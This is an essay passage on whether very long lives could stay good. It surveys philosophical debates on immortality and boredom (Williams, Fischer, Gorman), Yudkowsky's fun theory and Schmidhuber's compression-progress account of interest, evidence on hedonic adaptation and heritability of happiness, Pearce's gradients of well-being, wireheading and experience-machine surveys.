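Even if all four steps are right, they don't establish when the boredom would arrive. Ten thousand projects lasting fifty years each would fill half a million years. The three-hundred-year figure comes from Čapek's plot, and Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin find it implausible that everybody would have lost interest in life so soon. The modest form of fun theory requires only that a very long life can stay good, which could be true even if Williams were right about eternity.

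### Fischer's reply

In *When Death Comes Too Late*, Hauskeller (2021) reports that most critics have rejected Williams's arguments. John Martin Fischer is probably the most persistent of them. He separates self-exhausting pleasures, which people have little reason to seek again, from repeatable ones, which stay rewarding if spread out sensibly. He and Mitchell-Yellin quote Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it.

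Music and sex are better examples than water. Thirst is the sort of conditional desire that Williams set aside, since nobody stays alive in order to drink. Fischer imagines a comfortable endless life with good meals, beautiful music and, once a month, great sex. He agrees that it lacks much of what people care about, including friendship and achievement, but he finds it hard to believe that the person living it would have *no* reason to prefer it to death.

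Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also think that Williams's supporters rely on a bad metaphor, in which life is a library with a large but fixed number of books. New novels keep appearing, and people read old ones differently as they gain experience of life. New diseases keep appearing too, so there will always be cures to look for. The disease example doesn't help fun theory, which concerns life after such dangers have gone, but this objection doesn't apply to the examples of novels and friendships.

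Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin's best example is friendship. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines an immortal who has seen billions of works of art and has "gotten what there is to get out of them". They reply that it would be bizarre to say this about friends, because insights aren't the main thing people get from a friend. If they are right, Yudkowsky's account of novelty as learning leaves out one of the things most likely to keep a long life interesting.

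Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, answers that boredom depends on whether anything seems interesting and worthwhile, and that having pleasant things to do may not help. Gorman sorts boredom along two lines, by whether it passes and by whether it concerns one activity or everything:

| | Bored with one thing | Bored with everything |
|---|---|---|
| Fleeting | Four episodes of a series in a row | A day when nothing appeals |
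| Insurmountable | A favourite film on the hundredth viewing | Nothing left that could ever hold one's interest |

Gorman holds that being interested in something means engaging with aspects of it that one can care about, and that a person can use these aspects up. Boredom is insurmountable when they are used up, and fleeting when they only seem to be, because doing the same thing in the same way produces a kind of tunnel vision. Williams's argument needs the kind of boredom in the bottom right-hand corner, and hardly anything in ordinary life resembles it closely enough to serve as evidence.

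Gorman thinks such boredom might also spoil repeatable pleasures. This is plausible, since people who are bored with everything don't usually enjoy simple pleasures like food. But it assumes that when projects run out, boredom comes first and the pleasures then fail. Fischer can reply that the pleasures would have prevented the boredom, and neither of them has an actual case of endless life to cite as evidence.

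### If there is always more time

An immortal might still care about things but never get round to them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call this motivation-boredom, and use "content-boredom" for the loss of categorical desires, which worried Williams. The worry about motivation comes from philosophers such as Todd May. He argues that an immortal could be a philosopher first and a novelist later, and that even friendship would matter less with so little at stake.

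Their answer depends on the kind of immortality. A medical immortal is safe from ageing and disease but can still die in other ways, such as falling off a cliff. They cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that such people would live 5,775 years on average. If the yearly risk stayed constant, about 84% would survive a thousand years and about 18% would survive ten thousand, so nobody could safely assume that there would always be time. A true immortal can't die at all. They place the robust immortal between the two, as someone who could die but happens never to, and who might know this and feel lucky enough to want to use the time well.

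Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin say that medical immortality is the only kind people can reasonably hope for. This reply is less reassuring when applied to the people fun theory imagines, who may be able to make accidents very rare or keep copies of their own minds. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin's other reply doesn't depend on the risk of death. Some opportunities are temporary and some needs are urgent, however long a person lives. The pyramids are crumbling, a child takes its first steps only once, and someone in agony gets no comfort from having plenty of time later.

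### Gorman's middle position and the goldfish

Gorman thinks an immortal could avoid insurmountable boredom, but nobody can be confident of doing so. It would take either infinitely many projects that suit one's character or a single project that never ends and never becomes tedious. Mastering every instrument would not be enough, even if people kept inventing new ones, because a trumpet with a slightly longer bell offers no new challenge. Trying to paint the best picture one has ever painted looks more promising, since each success sets a new standard and the methods can vary enormously.

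Even this project has a weakness, because a painter could improve forever without getting much better if each step closed half the remaining gap to some ceiling. After twenty steps, the gap would be about a millionth of its original size. The painter could still pursue the goal but might no longer be able to see any improvement.

A third way to avoid boredom is to forget. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses the example of ornamental carp in a Neil Gaiman story, whose thirty-second memory means that their pool always surprises them. He argues that an immortal human would also have to forget nearly everything eventually, because a human brain has about eighty billion neurons and can hold only so much. People who object that this isn't what they meant by immortality should therefore reconsider. He thinks the person could survive such forgetting, provided that their personality and some central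 memories remain. This leaves open whether it is better to have a wide range of experiences before forgetting them, or one superb experience over and over.

Schwitzgebel guesses that a goldfish would say it wanted to carry on. But the goldfish doesn't notice the repetition, so its enthusiasm tells us little about how someone who does notice would feel. Gorman tests the same intuition with a therapist who offers a bored patient a pill that erases part of her memory, so that she can enjoy her old pursuits again. Anyone who finds this disturbing has some reason to expect that returning to forgotten pursuits would feel futile. Memory is also selective. People remember their graduation but not what they did ten days later, so an immortal might forget the dull afternoons at the chessboard and remember the discoveries that made chess worth learning. A stronger pill could erase those discoveries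 too, along with any memory of taking it, but then it is doubtful that the person enjoying the chess would be the same person who took the pill.

Gorman concludes that it would be irrational to accept or refuse the elixir with confidence. Nobody can know in advance how they would react to thousands of years of life, and expected value calculations fail when the stakes are infinite. A 3% chance of an infinitely bad life has an expected value of minus infinity, a 97% chance of an infinitely good one has a value of plus infinity, and the two have no defined sum. In *Immortality and Meaning* (2009), Mikel Burley had already argued that neither side of the debate has firm grounds for its claims, and he suspected that the debate itself was not yet coherent.

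The infinities come from treating the choice as irrevocable. Elina Makropulos had to decide again after three hundred years, and she decided to stop. If the choice recurs like this, each dose is a bet on only a few more centuries, so someone can take it without knowing anything about eternity. This doesn't answer Williams's claim that boredom must eventually come, but it greatly weakens his case for refusing the first dose.

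### Which repetitions are boring

Yudkowsky values boredom far more than most people do. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he names it, along with sympathy and consciousness, as one of three human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the expected value of the future. He then has to explain why it is fine for a person to breathe forever but not to play the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever.

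He answers that repetition is harmless at the lowest and highest levels. The lowest level includes things like breathing and cell division, which support everything else and allow so little variation that nobody could avoid repeating them. The highest level includes things like thinking, or changing one's beliefs when the evidence changes, which stay the same in outline but leave room for immensely many different thoughts. A scientist's life would not become richer if she got bored with evidence and decided to believe whatever she read on an internet forum. People should look for novelty at the levels in between, in games, theories and works of art, and it has to be more than a trivial change such as recolouring a few pixels in a game level.

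Some commenters wanted a simpler rule, and one suggested that people don't get bored with what they do unconsciously or what they do only as a means to something else. The part about means can't be right, since factory work is often very boring even though it is a means to a wage. The part about unconscious activity works better because it covers breathing and also driving a familiar road, which is too complicated to belong at Yudkowsky's bottom level.

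Yudkowsky has a small fear, which he calls unreasonable, that fully understanding intelligence would make even the top level boring to him. He imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game because every game is different. Then it gains the ability to watch its own program run, and sees the same routine repeatedly score the same kinds of position and pick the top branch. One commenter asked whether a musician loses interest in a Bach partita after learning to take it apart completely. Yudkowsky's own reassurance is that knowing roughly how a mind works isn't the same as watching every step, and that a mind that can edit itself could reasonably exempt such steps from boredom.

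### Would every intelligent mind want novelty?

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being need not share the human taste for novelty. Every agent has to divide its effort between exploiting the best method it knows and exploring for a better one, but boredom is only one way to explore, and not the most efficient. Humans may have evolved boredom because exploring was useful, just as they evolved to enjoy sex because it produced children. People now want novelty for its own sake, which fun theory calls a terminal value, just as they enjoy sex while using contraception.

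Yudkowsky's contrasting case is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose its factory makes 100 paperclips a day, and a day spent looking for improvements has a 1% chance of finding a method that makes 110. The factory loses 100 paperclips by searching for a day, and gains on average a tenth of a paperclip for each day it has left, so the search is worthwhile if more than 1,000 days remain. Once the easy improvements have been found and the chance falls to 0.01%, more than 100,000 days must remain. The machine would therefore explore a lot at first, then less and less, and eventually just repeat its best method, with no need for boredom. Yudkowsky wonders whether older people tolerate repetition for a related reason, since they have less time left to use what they find.

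He expects that some aliens might likewise spend their civilisation's whole existence playing the best level of the best video game they ever found. Others might find enough novelty in a slightly different shade of pixel.

Yudkowsky still holds this view. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, counts the idea that a clever AI would inevitably value novelty among the bad arguments for rushing to build one.

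*Varieties of Doom*, a November 2025 post by jdp, takes the other side. He had reread Yudkowsky's summary of fun theory and found less in it about the mechanics of fun than he remembered. He thinks boredom is more like a property of the whole system, tied to how fast the system is learning, than like a taste for fat. Programs that generate text one word at a time tend to get stuck repeating themselves, because each repetition makes the next more likely, so any working AI agent needs a way to break loops. Boredom could be the same mechanism working over longer periods, or a drive to explore more when learning slows down. He puts the chance that AI successors would get bored in a way people could value at 90%, after allowing that some versions of boredom wouldn't be worth having.

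That allowance looks too small. Breaking loops is useful to almost any agent, but an agent can avoid exact repetition and still do the same thing in every way that matters to a human. This is Yudkowsky's point about the pixels. The agent running the paperclip factory could be excellent at avoiding loops and have no desire for new kinds of experience. Still, the post gives a good reason to expect other minds to have *something* like boredom, a possibility that Yudkowsky's sharp contrast between humans and optimisers makes easy to overlook.

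### Hanson's objection

The first comment on *In Praise of Boredom* came from the economist Robin Hanson, who asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. Plenty of people, he said, are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as the money and status keep coming. When they do want novelty, such as a new car every year or a promotion every two, he thought they want it as a sign of status rather than as a way to learn something.

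Another commenter thought that such lives change more from year to year than they appear to, and that these people would find a truly static world unbearable. He also suggested that people might value learning when they think about life in the abstract but neglect it from day to day. Someone else divided gamers into those who can play Mario Kart thousands of times and those who must have the new Final Fantasy, and asked why the second group, if it needs ever more complicated games, should get more than half of the resources.

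Yudkowsky has a partial defence. He says he is mainly concerned with how boredom *should* work in the long run, and he expects the present human version to be cruder. But he also calls a steady trickle of new insight a human terminal value, which is a claim about people as they are. Hanson seems right about how much people differ, since nearly everybody wants some variety but far fewer seem to want a lifetime of deep lessons. Fun theory can still describe a life that curious people have reason to want. The objection is stronger against Yudkowsky's claim that losing boredom would lose most of the value of the future, because a world of contented bowlers would have lost little by the bowlers' own standards.

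### Schmidhuber's formula

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had arrived at a similar view of boredom by way of machine learning. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, treats a learner as something that tries to store its experience in as few bits as possible. Any pattern it finds lets it store the same experience more briefly. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, replaces a great many separate facts about falling apples. An experience is beautiful to the learner if it compresses well, and interesting while the compression is still *improving*. He writes this as

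I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t,

where B is the beauty of the data D to an observer O at time t, and I is its interestingness. In practice, the learner's reward for one step of learning is the number of bits saved:

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Here h is everything observed so far, p_old and p_new are the learner's compression methods before and after the step, and C is the number of bits each method needs to reproduce h.

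Suppose someone hears the same recording three times. The numbers are invented.

| Recording | Bits needed at first | After one hearing | After two | After three | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New song | 1,000 | 700 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| White noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Silence | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The song yields 300 bits of interest on the first hearing, 200 on the second and none on the third. Silence and noise are both boring because a listener has nothing left to learn from the first and could never learn anything from the second. The formula therefore correctly rates as boring both randomly coloured pixels and the grain in Peer's table legs, which Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition would count as new fun.

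It also implies that any fixed stock of experience holds a finite amount of interest. The total savings on a fixed set of data equal the bits needed at first minus the bits needed at the end, and no method can compress the data below the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. A mind that wants more interest will need new data with patterns it hasn't found.

Schmidhuber's evidence about people was mostly anecdotal. When he learned to juggle after the age of 25, he noticed an idiotic grin in the mirror whenever he improved. He later saw the same grin on his small daughter when she first stood up. He also cited a 2005 study by Itti and Baldi, in which a related measure of surprise explained some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches. He proposed asking people to rate their enjoyment while they learned to predict sequences of events, to see whether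 enjoyment peaked when their predictions were improving fastest.

The theory leaves a lot out, as Schmidhuber says himself. It doesn't cover the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, or of a song that someone loves because it was playing during their first kiss. It can't explain why Bostrom's cup of tea is still welcome after two centuries. It also leaves out what the patterns are about. Yudkowsky raised this problem from the audience when Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the goal for an AI at the 2009 Singularity Summit. A box could encrypt a million zeros, so that they look like noise, and then reveal the key, which would let an observer replace a million bits with a few hundred. By the formula, this is about 2,000 times as interesting as the song, and it would be as interesting again the next day with another key, though most people would be bored by then.

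### Switching boredom off

A mind that can edit itself could easily escape tedium by removing its capacity for boredom, as Peer did. Whether this would solve Williams's problem depends on what boredom is. Williams describes Elina Makropulos's boredom as almost a kind of perception, a response to how little her relation to the world still offers her. If he is right, removing her boredom would add nothing to her life and would leave her unable to notice what it lacked.

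However, people can also get bored with an activity that still has more to offer. A mathematician who can't face another equation after seven hours hasn't run out of mathematics, and on Gorman's account she is suffering from tunnel vision. If she could shorten that kind of boredom, she would gain hours of real interest. Yudkowsky's exemption for the chess computer is a similarly modest edit, since the games still vary even if the program stays the same. Both changes help a person enjoy something of interest in the activity, whereas Peer's change would work equally well if the activity had nothing of interest in it.

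The second half of Williams's dilemma applies to anyone considering the complete change. If someone wants to live another thousand years to keep discovering things, that wish gives her no reason to become a person who would be just as happy carving table legs. The change would leave her problem unsolved. Hanson's contented winners never cared much about discovery, but they might still lose something. Another commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* thinks boredom also keeps people moving between their goals, by making them restless when one goal has taken up too much time. Without boredom, a man might go on winning the same game all evening and forget to go home to his family.

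## How far pleasure can be increased, and whether pleasure is enough

Giving people more of the pleasure they already have is a simpler plan than redesigning boredom. But hedonic adaptation might make even a huge improvement in people's circumstances feel ordinary after a few months.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

The psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published the best-known evidence in 1978. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, 22 people who lived near winners but hadn't won, and 29 people recently paralysed in accidents. Everyone rated their happiness and their enjoyment of everyday things, such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend, from 0 to 5.

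| | Happiness before | Happiness now | Happiness expected in future | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Neighbours | 3.32 | 3.82 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 4.41 | 2.96 | 4.32 | 3.48 |

The winners were hardly happier than the neighbours and enjoyed everyday things less, perhaps because winning had raised their standard of comparison. People often retell the study as if both groups had returned to normal, but the accident victims were clearly less happy than the neighbours. The researchers also interviewed everyone only once and relied on memory for the earlier scores, so they couldn't observe anybody adapting. And with two groups of 22, they had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.85 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average.)

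A much larger Swedish study suggests they could easily have missed a real benefit. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Chance alone determined how much each player won compared with others in the same group, and the covering letter didn't mention lotteries. Each $100,000 of prize money raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, with no sign that the effect faded. If the effect is proportional, a million dollars would add about 0.37 standard deviations.

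The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller, and Lindqvist and colleagues couldn't distinguish them from zero. Winning seems to have improved how the winners judged their lives more than how they felt. This is more disappointing for people who want to increase pleasure than for Yudkowsky, who relies on what people would want on reflection. But the Swedish winners still had the same brains and bodies, so we can learn little from lotteries about the effects of larger changes.

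### How much of happiness is inherited?

Yudkowsky also mentions research that attributes up to 80% of the variation in happiness to genes. The figure probably comes from a study of several thousand middle-aged twins by Lykken and Tellegen (1996). *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon* attributed 44–52% of the variation in well-being at any one time to genes. The estimate near 80% applied only to variation in the stable part of well-being, which excludes ups and downs between surveys.

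Later estimates are mostly lower. *Swedish Well-Being* (2026) gives the usual range for heritability as 30–40%, or 60–70% for the stable part of well-being. In *Living happily ever after* (2026), de Vries, Middeldorp and Bartels followed 16,030 people in the Netherlands through at least four surveys over 8 to 20 years and estimated the heritability of lasting high well-being at 52% or 61%, depending on the cut-off. *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence* (2026) reports about 50% in the first two rounds of surveys and 26% in the third, when the participants were older.

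None of these figures measures how far a better environment could raise happiness. Heritability is the share of the differences within a particular population that goes with genetic differences. Researchers can estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half as much of the genetic variation:

heritability = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation).

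*Worldwide Well-Being* (Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues, 2023) simulated twins in 157 countries, using each country's actual average and spread of well-being. National averages ranged from about 2.4 out of 10 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland. The simulation started with correlations in well-being of 0.38 for identical twins and 0.19 for fraternal twins, which are typical of studies within one country. These imply a heritability of 38% and no effect from the environment that twins share. In the pooled sample the correlations rose to 0.50 and 0.34, so heritability fell to 32% and the shared environment accounted for 18% of the variation.

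The differences between countries, unlike the twins, are real. A study confined to Finland can't detect the benefit of living in Finland, because every participant has it. Likewise, present heritability figures can't rule out large gains from circumstances no human has yet lived in.

### Can life improve fast enough?

In *Continuous Improvement* (2009), Yudkowsky asks whether people's lives could improve faster than they adapt to the improvements. He suspects that emotions evolved to direct animals towards the next achievable goal, and that there was therefore little selection pressure for lasting contentment. People could instead delete their adaptation to good events, but he hesitates because comparing good events with less good ones may be part of what makes them enjoyable, and because the change seems close to tampering with boredom.

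One commenter thought boredom and adaptation were quite different. Someone who reads the same book every day gets bored, whereas someone who gets a new book every day and no longer feels excited has adapted. If that's right, removing adaptation is safer than removing boredom, because the reader would still want a new book.

Yudkowsky's usual rule is to try changing the environment before changing the mind. Suppose that life has to get 10% better every year for people to stay ahead of adaptation. If pleasure can reach at most M times its starting level, the improvement can last for

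t = ln M / ln 1.1 years.

His first value for M is a joke. He guesses that an orgasm releases a microgram of extra neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between brain cells, and that they are as dense as water. He then asks how good an orgasm could get before the chemicals collapsed into a black hole. Larger black holes have a lower average density, so even water will form one if there is enough of it. The limit is around 100 million times the mass of the Sun, or 10⁴⁷ ordinary orgasms. If pleasure grew by 10% a year, it would reach that limit in about 1,140 years.

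A brain that stored pleasure as a 64-bit floating-point number, a standard computer format, could go further. The format can reach about 10³⁰⁸, enough for about 7,440 years of growth. But it keeps only about 16 significant digits, so the pleasure of an ordinary human orgasm would eventually be lost to rounding. Flipping one bit could make a person 10¹⁵⁴ times happier, and flipping the sign bit would turn their pleasure into pain.

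A serious question is whether a bigger number would produce a bigger feeling. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know what has to happen to a pattern of bits for it to become an experience. If writing down a larger number is enough, the supply problem is solved. One commenter thought this looked very much like wireheading, and that seems right, since nothing in the person's life would improve except the number.

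If more pleasure requires a larger brain or more computation, physics sets the limit. Nothing travels faster than light, so a growing mind can reach resources at most in proportion to t³, the volume of an expanding sphere. Growth of 2% a year overtakes that surprisingly suddenly. After 1,000 years, t³ is a billion and 2% growth has multiplied the starting amount by only about 400 million. After 2,000 years, t³ is 8 billion and the multiple is about 1.6 × 10¹⁷. (One commenter said that current physics allows the information in a sphere to grow only with the square of its radius, which would make matters worse.)

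Yudkowsky calculates a maximum lifespan on the generous assumption that fun grows with the cube of brain size. For fun to increase by 2% a year, the brain then has to grow only about 0.66% a year, or tenfold about every 350 years. The observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so 80 tenfold increases would take 28,000 years. This calculation starts with a brain of one atom, but a human brain already has about 10²⁶, which leaves 54 tenfold increases, or about 19,000 years.

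The microgram is a guess, and nobody knows whether people need 10%, 2% or any fixed percentage. The exact rate matters less than whether people need *percentage* growth at all, since halving the rate only about doubles the time. Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking they might is Weber's law, which says that people notice proportional differences. Someone who can just feel two extra grams on top of 100 will need about 20 extra grams on top of a kilogram. The law works well for weights, but applying it to how people enjoy their lives is a much larger claim.

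Robin Hanson objected that no known law limits economic value per atom. Yudkowsky grants that a memory card describing the first 10,000 Busy Beaver machines might be worth an enormous amount, but its owner would need unbounded computing power to enjoy most of it, so storing the information densely wouldn't help much.

Yudkowsky leaves open how much improvement people need. If they needed their minds to grow by only a fixed amount each year, they might last until the end of the universe, and they could have children too. When minds and population both grow steadily, the resources they need grow with the square of time, which is within the limit. He also doubts that anyone needs to imagine being the size of a galaxy. He wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow.

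Commenters suggested simpler remedies. One compared pleasure to a stereo whose volume fades too slowly to notice and then jumps back up, which would provide a regular treat without any growth. Another said that random ups and downs would satisfy him if they were big enough, because his memory was bad. These ideas might well work on feelings, but they wouldn't satisfy someone who wants life to actually get better.

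Yudkowsky makes one exception to his rule about changing the environment first. If people have a genetic level of happiness that circumstances can't change much, he would delete it "without a qualm". A commenter objected that his own low baseline made him create things.

### Pearce's gradients of well-being

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce argued that we should use biotechnology to abolish suffering throughout the living world and replace it with lifelong happiness. He would start by raising people's usual level of mood. Parents might first choose genes that favour a cheerful temperament, and their descendants could eventually feel better on a bad day than anyone now feels on a good one.

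Pearce wants what he calls gradients of well-being, in which people still feel better or worse depending on what happens to them, rather than equal happiness for everybody all the time. Suppose a person's mood now varies between −10 and +10 on an invented scale, and Pearce's programme raises the whole range by 80. A failed experiment that now lowers her mood from 5 to −5 would then lower it from 85 to 75. The drop would still alert her to the problem and give her a reason to fix it, but she would never suffer.

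This has two big advantages over endless growth. It requires one large improvement instead of a percentage increase every year, so Yudkowsky's arithmetic doesn't apply. It also preserves a person's preferences. Adding 80 to everything keeps the order and the gaps the same, so someone who prefers Mozart to Wagner, or one friend to another, will still do so afterwards.

Existing people provide some evidence that a higher baseline of happiness needn't make someone indifferent. Baselines already differ a great deal, partly for genetic reasons, and cheerful people don't seem any less attached to their friends or their work. de Vries and colleagues found that people with lasting mental health were more optimistic and had more social support. The genetics is at an early stage, though. Røysamb and colleagues reported that the variants identified by then explained only 1–2% of the differences in well-being,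 which would give parents little basis for selecting happier children.

Weber's law is a problem here too, if it applies to pleasure. Going from 4 to 5 is a 25% increase, while going from 84 to 85 is an increase of about 1%, which a person might not notice. Engineers would have to sharpen people's sensitivity as they raised the baseline. Pain also interrupts whatever a person is doing, and someone in a wonderful mood might be slow to take her hand off a hot stove. Pearce suggests leaving such emergencies to reflexes or artificial devices. That may be enough to prevent burns, but it is less obvious what would alert someone to a problem like a bad marriage.

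These are engineering problems, however, and they don't show that a high baseline would be bad. Yudkowsky is willing to delete the set point, so he is close to Pearce on the practical question. They disagree more about value, since Pearce thinks only pleasure and suffering ultimately matter and Yudkowsky doesn't.

### The hedonist's case for wireheading

If pleasure is all that matters, wireheading would be a much quicker way to get it. It would stimulate people's brains to produce pleasure directly, without any of the activities that normally cause it. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send an electric current into certain parts of their own brains.

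Rats that compulsively press a lever to stimulate their brains may be a poor guide to what a life of intense pleasure would be like. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting something from liking it, and argues that such stimulation may produce a lot of wanting with little liking. A hedonist can therefore agree that compulsive lever-pressing is a miserable life and still ask whether life with a device that does produce intense pleasure would be good.

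With such a device, the usual complaints are harder to make. A good enough device would prevent boredom, which one commenter on *Continuous Improvement* thought would quickly set in for people with an orgasm button. If someone objects that the life is monotonous, the hedonist can reply that it doesn't feel monotonous to the person living it. Our distaste for such a life may also be a prejudice that evolution gave us, because ancestors who sat around enjoying themselves left fewer children.

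That last argument casts doubt on too much, because evolution also produced our liking for pleasure. If an evolutionary origin discredits the distaste, it should discredit the liking too. The wirehead's contentment doesn't show that the life is good either, since the device would make people content with *any* life, just as Peer's rewiring made him content with table legs. A hedonist who says that contentment is all there is to a good life is therefore assuming the conclusion. But a critic who finds wireheading empty has only expressed disagreement with hedonism, without refuting it.

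Pearce himself rejects wireheading, partly because wireheads would have no interest in raising children. This is a good practical reason, but it would no longer apply if machines looked after everyone.

### Nozick's experience machine

A wirehead misses out on love, discovery and nearly everything else that people enjoy. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, avoided this complication by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. In a later version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, people enter for life, forget that they have entered, and needn't stay outside to help others, because others can have machines too.

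Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. If they refuse even when it offers more pleasure than reality, they seem to care about something besides how their lives feel. For decades, many philosophers treated this as a decisive argument against hedonism.

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard suggested that people might refuse the machine only because they are reluctant to give up the life they have, which psychologists call status quo bias. He told students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Some were told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, objected that this made the machine the status quo instead of removing the bias. He asked students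 to advise a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in reality and half in the machine, where he had nearly all his best moments.

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) then changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) went back to asking people about themselves, and told one group that their friends and family had all entered their own machines.

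| Researcher | Choice | Participants | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original machine, or reality | 79 students | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or wake up in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or wake up rich in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, much happier in the machine | About 80 students | 54.5% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy in both | 81 online workers | 10% |
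| Weijers | A personal machine, or reality | 140 online workers | 42% |
| Weijers | The same, with friends and family in machines | 101 online workers | 68% |

The prison result is not very informative, because many people who value reality would still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% of De Brigard's participants chose reality but doesn't mention the prison, which makes the bias look far stronger than it is. The Monaco scenario is a better test, and the students who were given it divided evenly.

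Weijers had earlier argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine, but his later figures suggest it plays a smaller role. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in the story of Boris than in Nozick's scenario. He attributes 12 points to neutralising the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to their own present lives, but even if those 12 points are counted as status quo bias, it would explain only about 24 of the 40.

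Some other distractions are easy to identify. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine ignored the terms of the offer, for instance by worrying that it would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people. Friends and family clearly matter, since support rose from 42% to 68% when they had gone into machines too. Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, but his percentages are shares of people and don't measure how much each person values anything.

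Rowland's result is the most awkward for hedonists. With pleasure equal, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris, and seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the experience machine would be safer or more pleasant. The survey had no box for "it makes no difference", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious mistake. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 gave that view in their explanation. Still, somebody who is almost sure that only pleasure matters has a reason to pick reality when the pleasure is the same, in case reality matters too. The result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much pleasure they would sacrifice for it.

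### What surveys can show about value

Hedonists conclude from such experiments that there is no widespread intuition against their view and that Nozick's argument fails, as Stevenson (2018) recounts in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*. De Brigard (2025) makes a similar case in *Reality Doesn't Matter* and adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Second Life is a weaker example than it looks, because the other people in it are real.

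The experiments refute the claim that nearly everyone rejects the machine once the distractions are gone, but they can't show that hedonism is true. Even if everyone wanted to enter, they might all be mistaken, and a majority that preferred reality could be mistaken too. The argument from surveys to values has to be that many people care about reality *because* it is valuable, and it gets weaker whenever something else also explains their answers. Asking only philosophers wouldn't help much. In a study by Guido Löhr, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the scenario, compared with 39% of other people.

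Surveys matter more for Yudkowsky's theory than for hedonism, because he bases a good life on what people would want on reflection. Quick answers on a questionnaire are some evidence of where reflection starts, though they aren't reflection themselves. The simplest reading of the results is what Rowland calls pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, the view that reality matters but a large enough gain in pleasure can outweigh it. That would explain why people choose reality when pleasure is equal and are divided when the machine is much more enjoyable. It also fits the third premise of fun theory, that pleasure is part of a good life but not the whole of it.

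The same theory implies that the machine may be good for people who would still choose it after thinking it over, whatever the majority prefers, because their own desires determine what is good for them. Yudkowsky can say that his better world is good for the people who want it, but he can't use the majority's answers to show that those who choose the machine are wrong.

People may also accept a lot of artificial pleasure if it doesn't interfere with the rest of their lives. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that would make people feel good without changing what they perceived, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill is much closer to Pearce's programme than the machine is, since someone who takes it can still write a real novel or make a real friend.

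Nozick's first reason for staying out was that people want to *do* certain things, not just experience doing them. Boris's machine made him feel that he was striving for goals and facing tough situations, although he was doing neither. On this count, reality is better than the machine only if there is still something worth doing in it.

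## Challenge and choice when nothing needs doing

Yudkowsky thinks a good future would still contain hard work. *High Challenge* (2008) starts from the old prophecy that machines will do all the labour while people sit back and own the capital. Anyone who gets bored could play computer games, but games take effort too, so somebody would write programs that take over when a player gets stuck. It would then be simpler to make the games easy from the start, until the player just stares forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

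Yudkowsky calls a computer game "synthetic work". He thinks people who dream of abolishing work should aim instead at "removing low-quality work to make way for high-quality work". He makes an exception for goals where only the result matters. If a researcher has spent twenty happy years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien offers to sell her one for thirty dollars, she should buy it, because a single patient's suffering outweighs all the fun of the search. But such a goal can't occupy people forever, since they may reach it. For the long run, Yudkowsky wants goals that are good to pursue as well as to achieve.

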